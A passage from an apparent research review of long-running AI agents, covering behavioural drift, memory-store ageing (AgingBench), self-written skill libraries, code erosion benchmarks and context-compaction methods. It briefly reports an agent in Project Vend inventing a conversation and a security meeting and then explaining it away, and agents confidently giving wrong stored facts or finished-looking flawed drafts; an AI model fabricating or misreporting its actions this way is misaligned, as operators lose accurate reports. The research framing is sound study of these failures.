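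One question was about the model's favourite programming language. A model might say it had no preferences after filler but choose Python after real work. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like it was. In the main test, which used one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after real work than after filler.

The change was often present at the earliest point measured and did not grow steadily. Shuffled text from the session and text from unrelated sessions had similar effects, so the cause seems to be agent work in general, not a particular bad entry. That may be why compaction did not reliably reverse the change, since the summary still describes coding work.

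Nearly every model tested returned to its usual manner when given a short exchange that reminded it of its role and showed the expected style. Control tests suggest that the interruption mattered more than the exact content of the exchange. The exchange used far fewer resources than a reset and kept the history.

This kind of drift may not be worth removing from a coding session. A preference for Python is harmless, and the real history made tool calls more accurate when the agent continued the same task, probably because it still contained useful details. But in ordinary chat without tools, the same history led some models to write much longer answers and ignore a required format, which could break software that reads the output.

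### Agents left running

Reports from deployed agents are more vivid, but each describes a single case without a comparison. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month in 2025. It kept notes because the full history would not fit in its context. After a customer questioned its discounts, it announced a plan to end discount codes but offered them again within days.

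On 31 March it invented a conversation with a supplier's employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff pointed out that this was impossible, it sent alarmed emails to the company's security team. It then recorded a meeting with security that never took place, explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and went back to normal.

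Anthropic does not know what set this off or why it ended. A long history may have contributed, but so may the loss of earlier messages or inconsistencies in the set-up, in which the agent was told it was using email when it was using Slack. The recovery also complicates the argument for upkeep, because a false note seems to have helped the agent return to normal.

Anthropic's December 2025 update on *Project Vend* describes newer Claude models running a shop, with a second agent as chief executive. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two agents had talked all night and ended up writing to each other about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually dealt with this by giving firmer instructions rather than clearing the conversation.

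Conversations between copies of a model often end in a way characteristic of that model. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics, mostly for 20 turns. When the debates were mapped by meaning, each model's debates typically ended closer to one another than to the region where the nearest other model's debates ended. They also cite an earlier Anthropic finding that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. If where a conversation ends depends mainly on the model, agents whose conversation is cleared would probably drift the same way again.

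A model left alone may simply repeat itself. In *What Happens When You Leave an AI Alone?*, the developer Tim Kellogg's agent Strix, which runs on Claude Opus 4.5, describes some informal experiments. Strix reports that GPT-4o mini was invited to follow its curiosity and then ran for 30 rounds with no new input. The model kept proposing things to explore without exploring any of them, and 47% of the run was classed as collapsed into repetition.

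Adding a description of a character with values and a purpose reduced this to 34%. But in another test, neither 651 lines of a real agent's memory nor a four-line invented character reduced it below the original 47%. Some larger models barely repeated themselves. On a scale where 1 means consecutive outputs use the same words, Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.24, while a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 0.89.

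Strix attributes the difference to designs that use only part of the network for each token, but the models also differ in size and training. The account compares a model without input to a closed physical system running down, and this comparison has the same weakness as other arguments from entropy. The experiments added text and never removed any, so they cannot show whether the models repeated themselves because they kept rereading their own output or because they had nothing new to do.

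## Whether memory stores and workspaces decay over weeks of use

An agent that starts a session with an empty context can still pick up old faults from its notes and files. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) introduced AgingBench in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* to measure how reliable memory stores remain. In this test, an agent answers the same questions repeatedly as its store fills.

### Four kinds of ageing

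Zhu and colleagues separate four ways in which a memory can get worse:

- Compression: the system drops a detail when it first writes a memory or when it later rewrites it.
- Interference: the detail is still in the store, but similar entries crowd it out.
- Revision: a fact changes, and the agent answers with an older version.
- Maintenance: someone changes the agent itself, for example by switching to another model, and it loses things it knew.

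A program generates the histories. It starts with everyday conversations adapted from an earlier memory test, in one of six settings such as a personal assistant or a software project, and inserts the facts that the questions will cover. In one history, the user mentions in an early session that their library membership number is 46912. Later sessions include an uncle's number and a cousin's, and the user's coworking space keeps changing. Some questions require the agent to link facts from different sessions or count the items on a list. Because the program inserted every fact, it can mark the answers by rule, without another model as judge.

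The main runs last 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens. The unchanging facts all appear in the first eight sessions, and the agent answers questions at ten points between session 8 and session 50. Some further tests use 200 sessions, or about 444,000 tokens. The 50-session histories contain 24 versions of each changing fact, as much conflicting material as the researchers would otherwise spread over 200 sessions. A bad score at session 50 therefore reflects an amount of conflict that a real assistant might take far longer to encounter.

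### What fifty sessions did

The researchers tested ten memory systems, and four of them illustrate the range of designs. Plain retrieval stores every exchange and searches for the closest matches. In the notebook system, the model adds, rewrites and deletes its own notes after each session. The consolidating system keeps the latest session word for word and folds everything older into a summary of at most about 2% of the original length. Mem0, a widely used memory library, extracts facts from each exchange and uses a model to determine whether to add, update or delete entries.

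The table gives results for GPT-4o mini first and GPT-6 Luna second. Lower numbers are better.

| System | Facts missing at session 50 | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with a wrong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.57, 0.54 |
| Notebook | 0.76, 0.09 | 0.17, 0.03 | 0.50, 0.06 |
| Consolidating summary | 0.88, 0.97 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.19, 0.04 |
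| Mem0 | 0.10, 0.08 | 0.29, 0.18 | 0.87, 0.35 |

Plain retrieval never lost a fact, but its accuracy fell by 37 percentage points because the search increasingly returned other people's details instead of the user's. The consolidating system usually kept up with changes but lost almost everything the user had mentioned only once. It scored well in the last column partly because an agent that has forgotten a fact and says so doesn't count as giving an outdated answer.

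These failures are hard to notice. As plain retrieval got worse, GPT-4o mini rarely said it didn't know and more often gave a value belonging to someone else. The instructions asked for only a name or number, which discourages an agent from admitting doubt, so the result may exaggerate the problem. But the researchers also tried tasks that required using a stored fact, such as drafting an email to the user's nutritionist. Accuracy fell further, most of the failed drafts looked finished, and only a minority of the wrong replies asked the user for the missing detail.

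Two of the losses show how upkeep itself can delete information. One user said early on that they were loyal to a cosmetics brand. A summary kept this fact through session 30, but as the text grew, the line containing it moved from 40% of the way through the summary to 93%. The summary then exceeded its word limit, and the harness cut text from the end, including the brand. In another run, GPT-4o mini, which was maintaining the notebook, deleted 86 notes in a single update, leaving five. From then on it had only notes about other people's favourite brands, and by the end it was confidently naming one of those brands as the user's.

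### Finding the stage that fails

A wrong answer alone doesn't tell an engineer what to repair. Zhu and colleagues therefore put the same questions to an agent under three conditions:

1. The agent works normally.
2. Whatever the agent searches for, the search returns the stored entries that mention the right answer or one of its rivals. An improvement over the first condition points to a fault in retrieval.
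3. The agent receives the original passages of conversation instead of the stored entries. A further improvement points to information that the system lost or garbled when it wrote the memory.

Any errors left in the third condition are failures to use information the agent was given. Suppose an agent scores 60% normally, 85% with perfect retrieval and 97% with the original passages. Retrieval then accounts for 25 points of error, writing to memory for 12 and using the information for 3. Systems that put their whole memory in the prompt have no retrieval step to replace, so for those the researchers check whether the memory text contains the answer.

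In one case, a user's budgeting app, PennyTrack, works with ZephyrBank, while someone called Alex uses CoinWatch, which works with StarlingBank. At session 50, six of seven systems wrongly named StarlingBank as the bank that works with the user's app. Plain retrieval had found passages about both banks, but the one about StarlingBank said only that "it" worked with the bank, and the search had missed the passage that explained what "it" was. Plain retrieval and two other systems answered correctly when given better search results. Mem0 and two summarising systems did so only when given the original conversation, because they had never stored the link between PennyTrack and ZephyrBank or had since dropped it.

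The third condition is easier for the agent than real use because it removes the clutter. GPT-6 Luna made errors on at most 3% of questions with clean evidence. When the researchers mixed the same evidence into what the model had been reading at session 50, the error rate was 20% with Mem0 and 14% with the consolidating summary, but only 2% with plain retrieval.

### What a stronger model repairs

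Zhu and colleagues also compared these systems with an agent that read the entire history every time. The table gives accuracy at sessions 8 and 50 on facts that never changed.

| Model | Entire history | Plain retrieval | Notebook | Consolidating summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 93% → 8% | 95% → 58% | 48% → 19% | 52% → 7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 97% → 32% | 96% → 44% | 45% → 18% | 39% → 4% |
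| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99% → 79% | 98% → 62% | 93% → 88% | 78% → 6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% → 94% | 99% → 62% | 90% → 87% | 49% → 2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97% → 97% | 98% → 69% | 97% → 92% | 91% → 8% |

GPT-4o mini did very badly when given the whole history and much better with retrieval. The two newest models were more accurate with the whole history than with any alternative in the table. This is what one would expect if upkeep were a temporary aid for weaker models, at least for histories of up to 122,000 tokens. But a busy agent using 2,000 tokens a step would reach that length in only 61 steps.

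The researchers conclude that a stronger model improves only the stages it performs itself. With plain retrieval, the model chooses the search terms and reads the results, but an index determines which passages are returned, so even Haiku 5.5 lost 29 points. With the notebook, the model also writes and edits the notes, so a better model makes a large difference. No model fixed the consolidating summary, because its word limit forced out most of the history. *StaleBench* (2026) found that Mem0 also depends on the model used. When a smaller model decided on updates, the material Mem0 returned contradicted itself 65% of the time, compared with 3% for a larger model.

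In a more direct test, the researchers changed the model that wrote to the store at session 30 but kept the same model answering questions. When GPT-6 Luna took over a notebook from GPT-4o mini, the notebook kept 21% more of its original facts than it would have without the switch. With the reverse switch, it lost an extra 18%. Switching to a newer model doesn't always preserve more facts, though. When Haiku 5.5 took over a consolidating summary from Haiku 4.5, the summary lost an extra 64% of the facts. Plain retrieval doesn't use a model to write its store, so a switch couldn't cause it to lose facts.

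Longer histories caused a narrower problem. In the 200-session runs, GPT-6 Luna read all 444,000 tokens and still correctly answered 96% to 100% of questions about comparable facts that never changed. For facts with 30 versions, it gave the current version 83% of the time but the correct number of versions only 6% of the time. With six versions, it got the count right 92% of the time. Counting to 30 is harder than counting to six even in a fresh document, so age alone doesn't explain the gap. A running tally would avoid the counting problem, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents may need to record such values as changes happen.

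### When an old memory is worse than none

An agent that forgets a fact is usually no worse off than if it had never known it, but an outdated fact can mislead it. The shop's agent might look up the price of delivery to Ireland if it had no note about it, but may not check if its notes contain last year's price.

*TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a stream of 160 tasks in four phases. In each task, an agent picked a tool to process a file and then learned whether the choice was right. In the third phase, the tool that used to be right became wrong, and the agent was not told. An agent with append-only memory, which adds entries and never removes or overrides any, had done well until then, but in this phase it succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 31% for an agent with no memory. The result was almost the same, 20% against 30%, when the tasks ran real software on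 real files.

Their explanation fits in one line. Suppose the chance that an outdated entry reaches the agent is ξ, and the chance that the agent then follows it is η. Memory does more harm than good when

ξη > b

where b is the benefit of the entries that are still correct. If a search brings up last year's price 80% of the time and the agent believes it half the time, that causes errors in 40% of cases. The rest of the memory has to prevent more errors than that to be worth having.

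This shows that a store can become worse than having none, but not how often real ones do. The comparison covers only the phase right after everything changed. A fixed program chose the tools, whereas a language model might notice that two entries disagree. In the paper's one test with a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 58% of questions about changed facts correctly with append-only memory and 89% when the store kept only the newest value. That test didn't include an empty memory for comparison.

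*When Memory Lies* (2026) tests whether real models do better with an outdated memory or with none. Its agents move through a simulated world in which some squares are deadly, using a remembered map that may be out of date. In the main setting, GPT-4o reached its goal 14% of the time and died 74% of the time when it trusted an outdated map. With no map, it reached its goal 29% of the time and died 28% of the time. Claude and Qwen models were also about as safe or safer without a map. Checking each entry before use removed most of the harm without discarding the map.

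Removing an outdated entry is sometimes not enough. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the entries retrieved for an agent included the correct, latest value in 55 trials, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. *STALE* (2026), a test built from 400 conflicts between old and new information, found that a model may recognise that a memory is out of date and still fail to apply the new information.

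### Skills that agents write for themselves

Some agents save what they learn as "skills", written instructions for a type of task, and look them up for similar tasks. In *Library Drift*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue that such a collection decays if nobody manages it. Near-duplicates and outdated skills crowd out good ones, and the agent follows bad advice without any error message. They define library drift as the point at which an agent does worse with its skills than without them.

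The test used 100 short Python problems that Claude Opus 4.7 could not solve reliably. Over 100 rounds, the model wrote skills based on its failures on 60 problems and then attempted the other 40. The upkeep consisted of a limit of 50 active skills, the retirement of any skill that had clearly done harm over at least 100 uses, and a written guide to writing skills. The success rate on the 40 problems rose from 26% to an average of 58% over the last ten rounds. When the model kept writing skills but never saw them, its success rate did not change.

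That large gain isn't evidence of drift. No run removed both the limit and the retirement rule to let skills pile up, so the failure named in the paper's title could not occur. Doubling the limit to 100 skills produced an average gain of 32 points instead of 33, though results varied more between runs. The agent got worse only in a condition that cleared too much. There, the system retired skills after as few as 20 uses, which is too few to tell a bad skill from an unlucky one, and only two skills were left by the end. The success rate fell by about two points, less than one problem in 40.

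Before using a skill, a model decides whether any of the search results is worth using. Zhang and colleagues' table suggests that this step matters more than the writing guide, which they call the most valuable component. The gain fell to 8 points without the step and to 19 points without the guide. This fits the view that an agent can keep a lot of material as long as it chooses well what to read.

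Other papers give better examples of the decay itself, though with less measurement behind them. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a spreadsheet skill that grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including repairs for individual cells in particular files. Each repair had fixed a real failure, but a rule about cells P6 and Q6 is useless in the next spreadsheet. *SkillFlow* (2026), which compared 11 models, found that when a skill is wrong, models often repeat its mistake in later tasks. Most of the models could write skills, but they differed more in whether they could recognise and repair a bad one.

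Self-written skills may be useless from the start, in which case an agent will do badly however few it keeps. Zhang and colleagues cite a benchmark called SkillsBench, in which self-written skills added nothing on average, while skills curated by people added 16.2 points. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that self-written skills lowered scores on the same benchmark by 1.3 points, with an improvement in one of five set-ups.

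### Code that agents build on

*SlopCodeBench* isolates the effect of the workspace by carrying forward only the agent's code. It has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for other programming languages, then for more complex searches. Each stage starts a new session, which gets the new requirements and the existing code but not the earlier conversation. The agent never sees the tests.

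Besides checking whether the code works, the benchmark measures two kinds of untidiness. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how far the complexity has collected in a few tangled functions. Each function gets a mass,

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

where complexity is the number of independent paths through the function, which goes up with every "if". Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a project might have one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, for a mass of 200, and ten small functions with a combined mass of 200. Erosion is then 0.5. If the agent keeps adding special cases to the large function until it has a complexity of 40 and 225 lines, its mass is 600 and erosion is 0.75.

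Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in about as many. In one project, Claude Opus 4.7 let the main function grow from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, with seven near-identical blocks of code to handle seven options. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the first and the last. The share of stages in which the code passed all the core tests fell from 65% to 36%. No agent got through a whole problem without failing a test.

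The experiment can't show that messy code caused the later failures, because later stages may also be harder and no agent continued from a clean version of the same program. The researchers deliberately left out such a run because they wanted agents to build on their own earlier decisions, but it would still be the obvious next experiment.

In 473 human-run Python projects, average verbosity was 0.19, compared with 0.44 in the agents' code, and average erosion was 0.34, compared with 0.68. Erosion increased in 53% of the human projects, so human-run code also tends to get more tangled, but less often and by less than the agents' code. The rates of increase are less comparable than the levels, because each benchmark stage adds a whole feature, while the human figures compare saved versions sampled at random from a project's history, which might be a day or a year apart.

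The researchers also tried two prompts intended to produce cleaner code. One listed bad habits to avoid, and the other made the agent write a plan first. The list cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average. But except with GPT-5.4, the code still got worse from stage to stage at about the same rate as without the prompts. The prompts also raised the cost per stage by 12% on average, and the share of stages in which GPT-5.5 passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2% with the list and 8.2% with the plan.

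Both prompts try to prevent new mess, but neither gives the agent a separate job of clearing up old mess. OpenAI did handle old mess separately, first with Friday clean-ups and then with background tasks. By the earlier arithmetic, the prompts reduce new faults without adding any clearing, so continued decline is roughly what one would expect. *SlopCodeBench* therefore leaves open whether regular clean-up sessions would slow or stop the decline.

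Newer models have improved only in part. On the current leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra passes every test at 16.3% of stages, the best score but only slightly above GPT-5.5's 14.8%. At its highest effort setting, its verbosity is 0.16, below the human average, though the list of wasteful patterns has changed since the paper. Its erosion is 0.56, still well above the human level, and rises to 0.70 at medium effort. So this model writes much less redundant code than its predecessors but still crowds complexity into a few functions. The leaderboard gives only averages, so it doesn't show whether the rate of decline has changed.

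Agents scored much lower on sequences of changes than on isolated tasks, even when people had designed the original code. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released as EvoClaw, turns the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of new functionality. An agent works through the milestones in an order that respects their dependencies, building on its own earlier changes. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38%, whereas models scored over 80% on isolated tasks.

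The score combines how much of the new functionality works with how well the agent avoids breaking existing features. Agents kept adding features at a steady rate. Their main weakness was breaking old ones, and the resulting faults spread to later milestones faster than the agents fixed them, until in some cases work stalled. This is close to the runaway growth described in the argument that agents create disorder faster than they clear it. It is stronger evidence than untidiness scores because these faults stop the software from working.

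Some of the gap between 38% and 80% would appear even without decay, though. If an agent fails to build a feature that three later ones need, those three may fail as well, even if the agent works on them just as carefully. Deng and colleagues also found that agents lasted longer when they explored the code before changing it and tested their changes consistently. Those habits are part of doing each task properly, and they seem to prevent some of the mess that agents would otherwise have to clear.

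### Weeks of use that nobody has measured

None of these experiments followed an agent through weeks of real work. AgingBench uses generated conversations, and Zhu and colleagues say they don't claim to capture everything users do. Its simulated users mention an important fact once and never correct a wrong answer. Real users repeat themselves and complain, which would keep some memories fresh. But real notes are less orderly than planted facts, and real agents may accumulate kinds of conflicts that the generator doesn't produce. The coding benchmarks also leave out code review, where a colleague can reject a change.

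Reports from working systems, such as OpenAI's account of its codebase and Liu's records of 200 sessions, describe real use but can't be used to separate decay from other changes. Switching models is a particular complication because in AgingBench a switch alone could erase most of a summary.

A company could isolate the decay at modest cost by saving a copy of the agent's notes and files every week, then later giving the same model the same tasks with each copy. Zhu and colleagues already save the store at every checkpoint so that other models can answer questions from it. Doing the same with a working agent would show whether the agent performs better with its older notes than with its newer ones.

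## Whether clearing the context during a task helps, and who should decide when

Even an agent with accurate notes and tidy files can fill its context within a single task. Suppose the shop's agent is trying to find out why Irish customers see the wrong total at checkout. At step 4 it runs the tests and gets 3,000 lines of output, one of which shows that the code adds tax before taking off discounts. At step 9 it tries rounding prices earlier, which breaks refunds, so it undoes the change. At step 12 the owner tells it to leave the payments file alone, because the accountant's software reads it. At step 40 the agent still needs the line about tax, the result of the rounding attempt and the owner's instruction, but not the other 2,999 lines of test output.

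Clearing the context might make the agent cheaper to run or better at the task, and the evidence for these two benefits is very different. The baseline also matters, because a method can beat other ways of clearing and still do worse than keeping everything. If the agent that keeps everything has to stop when its context window is full, it may do worse only because it ran out of space.

### Hiding old results or summarising them

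In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) compared two common methods with an agent that kept its full history. They used SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Tool output made up about 84% of the text in an average turn, so a rule that removes only tool output can still remove most of the context.

The hiding rule keeps the last ten turns intact and replaces older tool output with a short placeholder. The shop's agent would lose the test log at around step 15, but it would keep its own remarks about the log, the record of the failed rounding fix and the owner's instruction. The other method waits until 31 turns have built up, then has a model summarise the oldest 21. After that, the agent's context includes the log, the failed fix and the instruction only if the summary mentions them.

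The table gives the share of problems solved and the cost per problem.

| Model | Everything kept | Old results hidden | Older turns summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
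| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Hiding old results cut the cost by more than half in four of the five cases. Neither method significantly raised the share of problems solved. The only significant changes in that share were the two falls in the last row, although the paper reports in its main text that neither method significantly reduces performance. These results are good evidence that clearing saves money, but no evidence that it improves the work. The saving may have shrunk since 2025, because the later study of 21 deletion rules found that continual deletion no longer saved money once cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price.

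Summaries worked no better than simply hiding old results, and they often made runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking averaged 52 turns with summaries, 44 with old results hidden and 50 with everything kept. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise make an agent stop. That is plausible, but with Qwen3-32B it was hiding old results that lengthened runs, by 13%.

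The number of turns to keep also needs tuning. In a 50-problem test with another coding agent, OpenHands, a ten-turn window did much worse than summaries, and the researchers had to widen it to 58 turns to match them. They think this is because OpenHands's history includes attempts that failed on syntax errors, which SWE-agent removes, so ten turns of it contain less useful information.

The researchers also combined the two methods, so that the harness hid old results from the start and summarised only after many more turns had built up. On 50 problems, this cost 7% less than hiding alone and 11% less than summarising alone. But costs went up when they combined the methods without adjusting their settings.

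### Clearing by what depends on what

A rule based on age can't tell that an old test log still matters to the current repair. Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, have the agent record such links as it works. Their method, Context Window Lifecycle or CWL, goes like this:

1. The agent marks where each stretch of work starts and ends, and labels it as exploration or action.
2. When it finishes exploring, it writes a short description of what it learned. When it starts an action, it names the explorations the action relies on.
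3. The harness stores these links as a graph.
4. Once the context passes a set size, usually 80,000 tokens, the harness removes finished work a piece at a time until the rest fits. It takes the oldest finished action first. It can remove an exploration only after removing every action that relied on it.

Within an exploration, the harness strips the agent's reasoning first, then search results, then file contents and command output. If that isn't enough, it removes the whole exploration and keeps only the description. It never removes the user's messages, and it doesn't call a model to decide what to remove.

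In the shop's case, reading the test log is an exploration, and the rounding attempt is an action that relies on it. The owner's instruction is safe, but the failed fix is among the first things cleared, because the method assumes that an action's effects are visible in the files. That is true of a successful edit, whereas a change that the agent tried and undid leaves nothing in the files, so the agent could forget it and try rounding again. CWL doesn't let the agent attach a description to an action, so the agent keeps the knowledge that rounding failed only if it happens to include it in a later exploration.

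Semenov and Dorofeev tested CWL by having GPT-5.4 do all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 one after another in a single session. It averaged 68.25% over five runs, compared with 68.40% for an agent that started a fresh session for each task. Each single-session run processed over 80 million tokens and cost about $55. On three other benchmarks, with three runs each, the two approaches scored within about three points of each other.

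The result is impressive as a test of endurance, but it compares CWL with fresh sessions, not with a full history. It shows that leftovers from earlier tasks did no measurable harm under CWL. It can't show that CWL kept the right things, because the 89 tasks are independent, so wiping the context after every task would have done just as well.

A small case study compared CWL with ordinary compaction on tasks that build on one another in three software projects. CWL cost 23% less. In the Linux kernel, the second task depended on code from the first, and the agent using CWL still had the details, while the agent using compaction had to look them up again. But the agent using CWL later got stuck in a loop while setting up an emulator and needed a person's help. With so few tasks, either outcome could be luck.

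With a context budget of about 50,000 tokens, costs were as little as a third of those with budgets above 120,000. Accuracy stayed the same, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent explored the same code again. Semenov and Dorofeev attribute part of the saving to a stable context that makes good use of the cache. That is hard to reconcile with how prompt caching works, since the harness keeps removing text near the start. The smaller context is a simpler explanation for the saving.

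### Asking the model whether now is a good time

In the methods so far, the harness starts clearing when some count reaches a limit, even if the shop's agent is halfway through working out why refunds broke. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* tests a method called SelfCompact, in which the model decides when to clear. Every so many tool calls, the harness prompts the model to check its work against a short list of conditions and answer "compress" or "continue", quoting evidence from its own history. The model should compress if it has settled part of the problem or is close to an answer, and continue if it is stuck or in the middle of a line of reasoning. If it chooses to compress, the same model writes a summary, and the harness keeps only the summary and the original task.

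The method needs no training. On three tests of web research, each with 150 questions, it gave these average scores and costs per question:

| Model | No compaction | Summary at 30% of the window | SelfCompact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.6%, $0.13 | 41.5%, $0.05 | 46.4%, $0.07 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.6%, $0.19 | 59.3%, $0.06 | 63.9%, $0.08 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 48.9%, $0.25 | 54.7%, $0.14 | 59.2%, $0.13 |

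The answers are better as well as cheaper. SelfCompact's lead of 4.5 to 4.9 points over a fixed threshold is the best evidence here that timing matters, though SelfCompact costs slightly more for two of the three models. Its lead over no compaction is harder to interpret, because agents without compaction had to stop when the context window filled up or they ran out of tool calls. Some of them may have failed because they ran out of room rather than because old material misled them.

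The maths results have a similar problem, because agents without compaction used about 16,000 tokens a question while SelfCompact used between 29,000 and 93,000, depending on the model. Some of SelfCompact's gain probably comes from this extra thinking. Fixed-interval summaries are a fairer comparison because they used almost as many tokens as SelfCompact, whose average lead over them was between 1.5 and 7.2 points.

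Badly timed summaries can lower a model's score. One analysis tracked a small Qwen model through 12 fixed-interval summaries on a set of olympiad problems and recorded each time its answer changed between right and wrong. The answer went from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times. Skipping every summary where the current answer was already right would have raised the score from 41.4% to 52.9%. No real harness could do that, since it would need to know the answers, but SelfCompact reached 45.5%.

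Models without the list of conditions chose poor times to summarise. When GLM-4.7-Flash decided without the list, its average fell from 46.4% to 41.0%, about the same as with the fixed threshold. So the gain depends on guidance that people wrote in advance, separately for maths and research. The study tested only open models and didn't cover coding. It suggests that the strongest commercial models might detect a cluttered context without being told what to look for.

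### Letting the model propose and the harness check

SelfCompact decides when to compact, but then replaces everything at once. Hao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-GC*, describe a more selective system from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu. The harness numbers every user request and tool result. A separate call to a model, the planner, then proposes one of three actions for any item it thinks the agent can spare:

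- "Fold" moves the exact text into storage and leaves a pointer, so the agent can get it back.
- "Mask" hides the middle of something long and repetitive.
- "Prune" deletes the item from the context, with no promise that the agent can recover it.

For the shop's agent, the planner might mask most of the test log and prune the output of the failed fix, while leaving the owner's instruction visible. The harness tries out the plan on a copy, throws away any invalid edits and applies the rest between turns. It also estimates whether the edit is worth making:

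benefit ≈ N(C − C′) − cost of breaking the cache − cost of planning

Here N is the number of times the agent will probably reread the context, and C and C′ are the costs of each reading before and after the edit. The company found from its own traffic that an immediate edit reduced the total cost when it removed more than about 30% of the context. The harness can delay smaller edits until the cache expires on its own.

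To test this, Hao and colleagues cut real sessions off partway through and cleared the context in different ways. A judge model, GPT-5.5, then decided whether the remaining context still held the details needed for the original session's later turns. In 33 difficult sessions, the context held them 85% of the time with Self-GC and between 55% and 70% of the time with four fixed rules. In 332 more typical sessions, the figures were 91% to 95% for Self-GC and 78% to 87% for the rules.

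But Self-GC also cleared less of the context in the difficult sessions, 44% compared with 62% to 70% for the rules, and a method that deletes less will tend to lose less of the information the agent needs. The paper doesn't compare the methods at the same level of deletion, so it's unclear how much of Self-GC's advantage comes from choosing well what to delete. The researchers also didn't check whether the agents went on to finish their tasks.

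One example suggests that the choice of what to clear matters. A user had repeatedly warned an agent not to replace a table's header. A rule that folded the oldest turns into a summary hid the warning, while Self-GC removed the failed attempts and kept the warning.

In live use, accounts with Self-GC sent the main agent 10% to 15% fewer input tokens during the day. That figure leaves out the tokens the planner used, so the net saving is smaller.

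### Training a model to compact

A planner or a list of conditions relies on whatever skill the model already has. Developers can also train that skill, as *CompactionRL* does by counting the summaries as part of each attempt. *Training Composer for longer horizons*, by Cassano and Rush, explains how Cursor did much the same for its coding model, Composer. When the context reaches a fixed length, the harness prompts the model with little more than "Please summarize the conversation". Training applies the attempt's final reward to every token the model produced, including those in the summaries.

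So if the shop's agent leaves the failed rounding fix out of a summary, tries the fix again and fails the task, the low reward counts against that summary too. But the reward covers only what the tests check. If no test checks for changes to the payments file, leaving the owner's instruction out of a summary doesn't lower the reward.

Cassano and Rush report that Composer's summaries average about 1,000 tokens, compared with over 5,000 for a carefully written summarising prompt, and halve the errors that compaction causes. They don't give a score with the full history, so their comparison doesn't show whether compaction beats keeping everything. In their example, an early version of Composer worked for 170 turns to get the game Doom running on an unusual processor, and at one point reduced more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. That summary listed the errors Composer had fixed and what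 was still broken.

*CompactionRL* explains the distribution of credit in more detail. The reward arrives once, at the end, perhaps thousands of tokens after a summary. A second model, called the critic, estimates how well the attempt is likely to turn out from each point, and training encourages tokens that led to better results than the critic expected. The final reward counts towards an earlier token with a weight of

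(γλ)ⁿ

where n is the number of tokens the model wrote between that token and the end, and γλ is slightly less than 1. If γλ were 0.9999, a summary followed by 10,000 more tokens would get about 37% of the full weight. Without this correction, training would treat the reward as if it came at the end of every stretch between summaries, and an early summary would get as much credit as the last one. Leaving out the correction lowered the score of GLM-4.5-Air on SWE-bench Verified from 66.4% to 63.0%.

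Rewarding the summaries helped too. When the researchers trained the same model with compaction but left the summaries out of the reward, it scored 64.5%. The difference was larger on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where rewarding the summaries raised the score from 21.7% to 26.2%. Rewarded summaries grew longer and more detailed during training, while unrewarded ones shrank, so short summaries like Composer's aren't always best.

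*CompactionRL* also includes the most useful comparison with a full history. The researchers gave GLM-4.5-Air a window of 160,000 tokens, which they considered enough to keep everything, and compared that with an 80,000-token window and up to three summaries. These are the scores on 200 SWE-bench Verified problems:

| Training | Tested with summaries | Tested with everything kept |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.8% | 59.5% |
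| Trained with everything kept | 62.8% | 64.0% |
| Trained with summaries | 66.4% | 61.8% |

Before reinforcement learning, compaction made almost no difference to the answers. Afterwards, each model did best with the kind of context it had trained on, and the one trained to summarise beat the one trained on full histories by 2.4 points, and by 4.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Part of the lead could come from extra room, since three summaries allow up to 320,000 tokens in total. This is still the strongest evidence in this literature that clearing can improve an agent's work as well as lower its running costs. Z.AI has since used the method to train GLM-5.2, a much larger model.

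But neither Cursor nor *CompactionRL* trains the model to choose when to compact.

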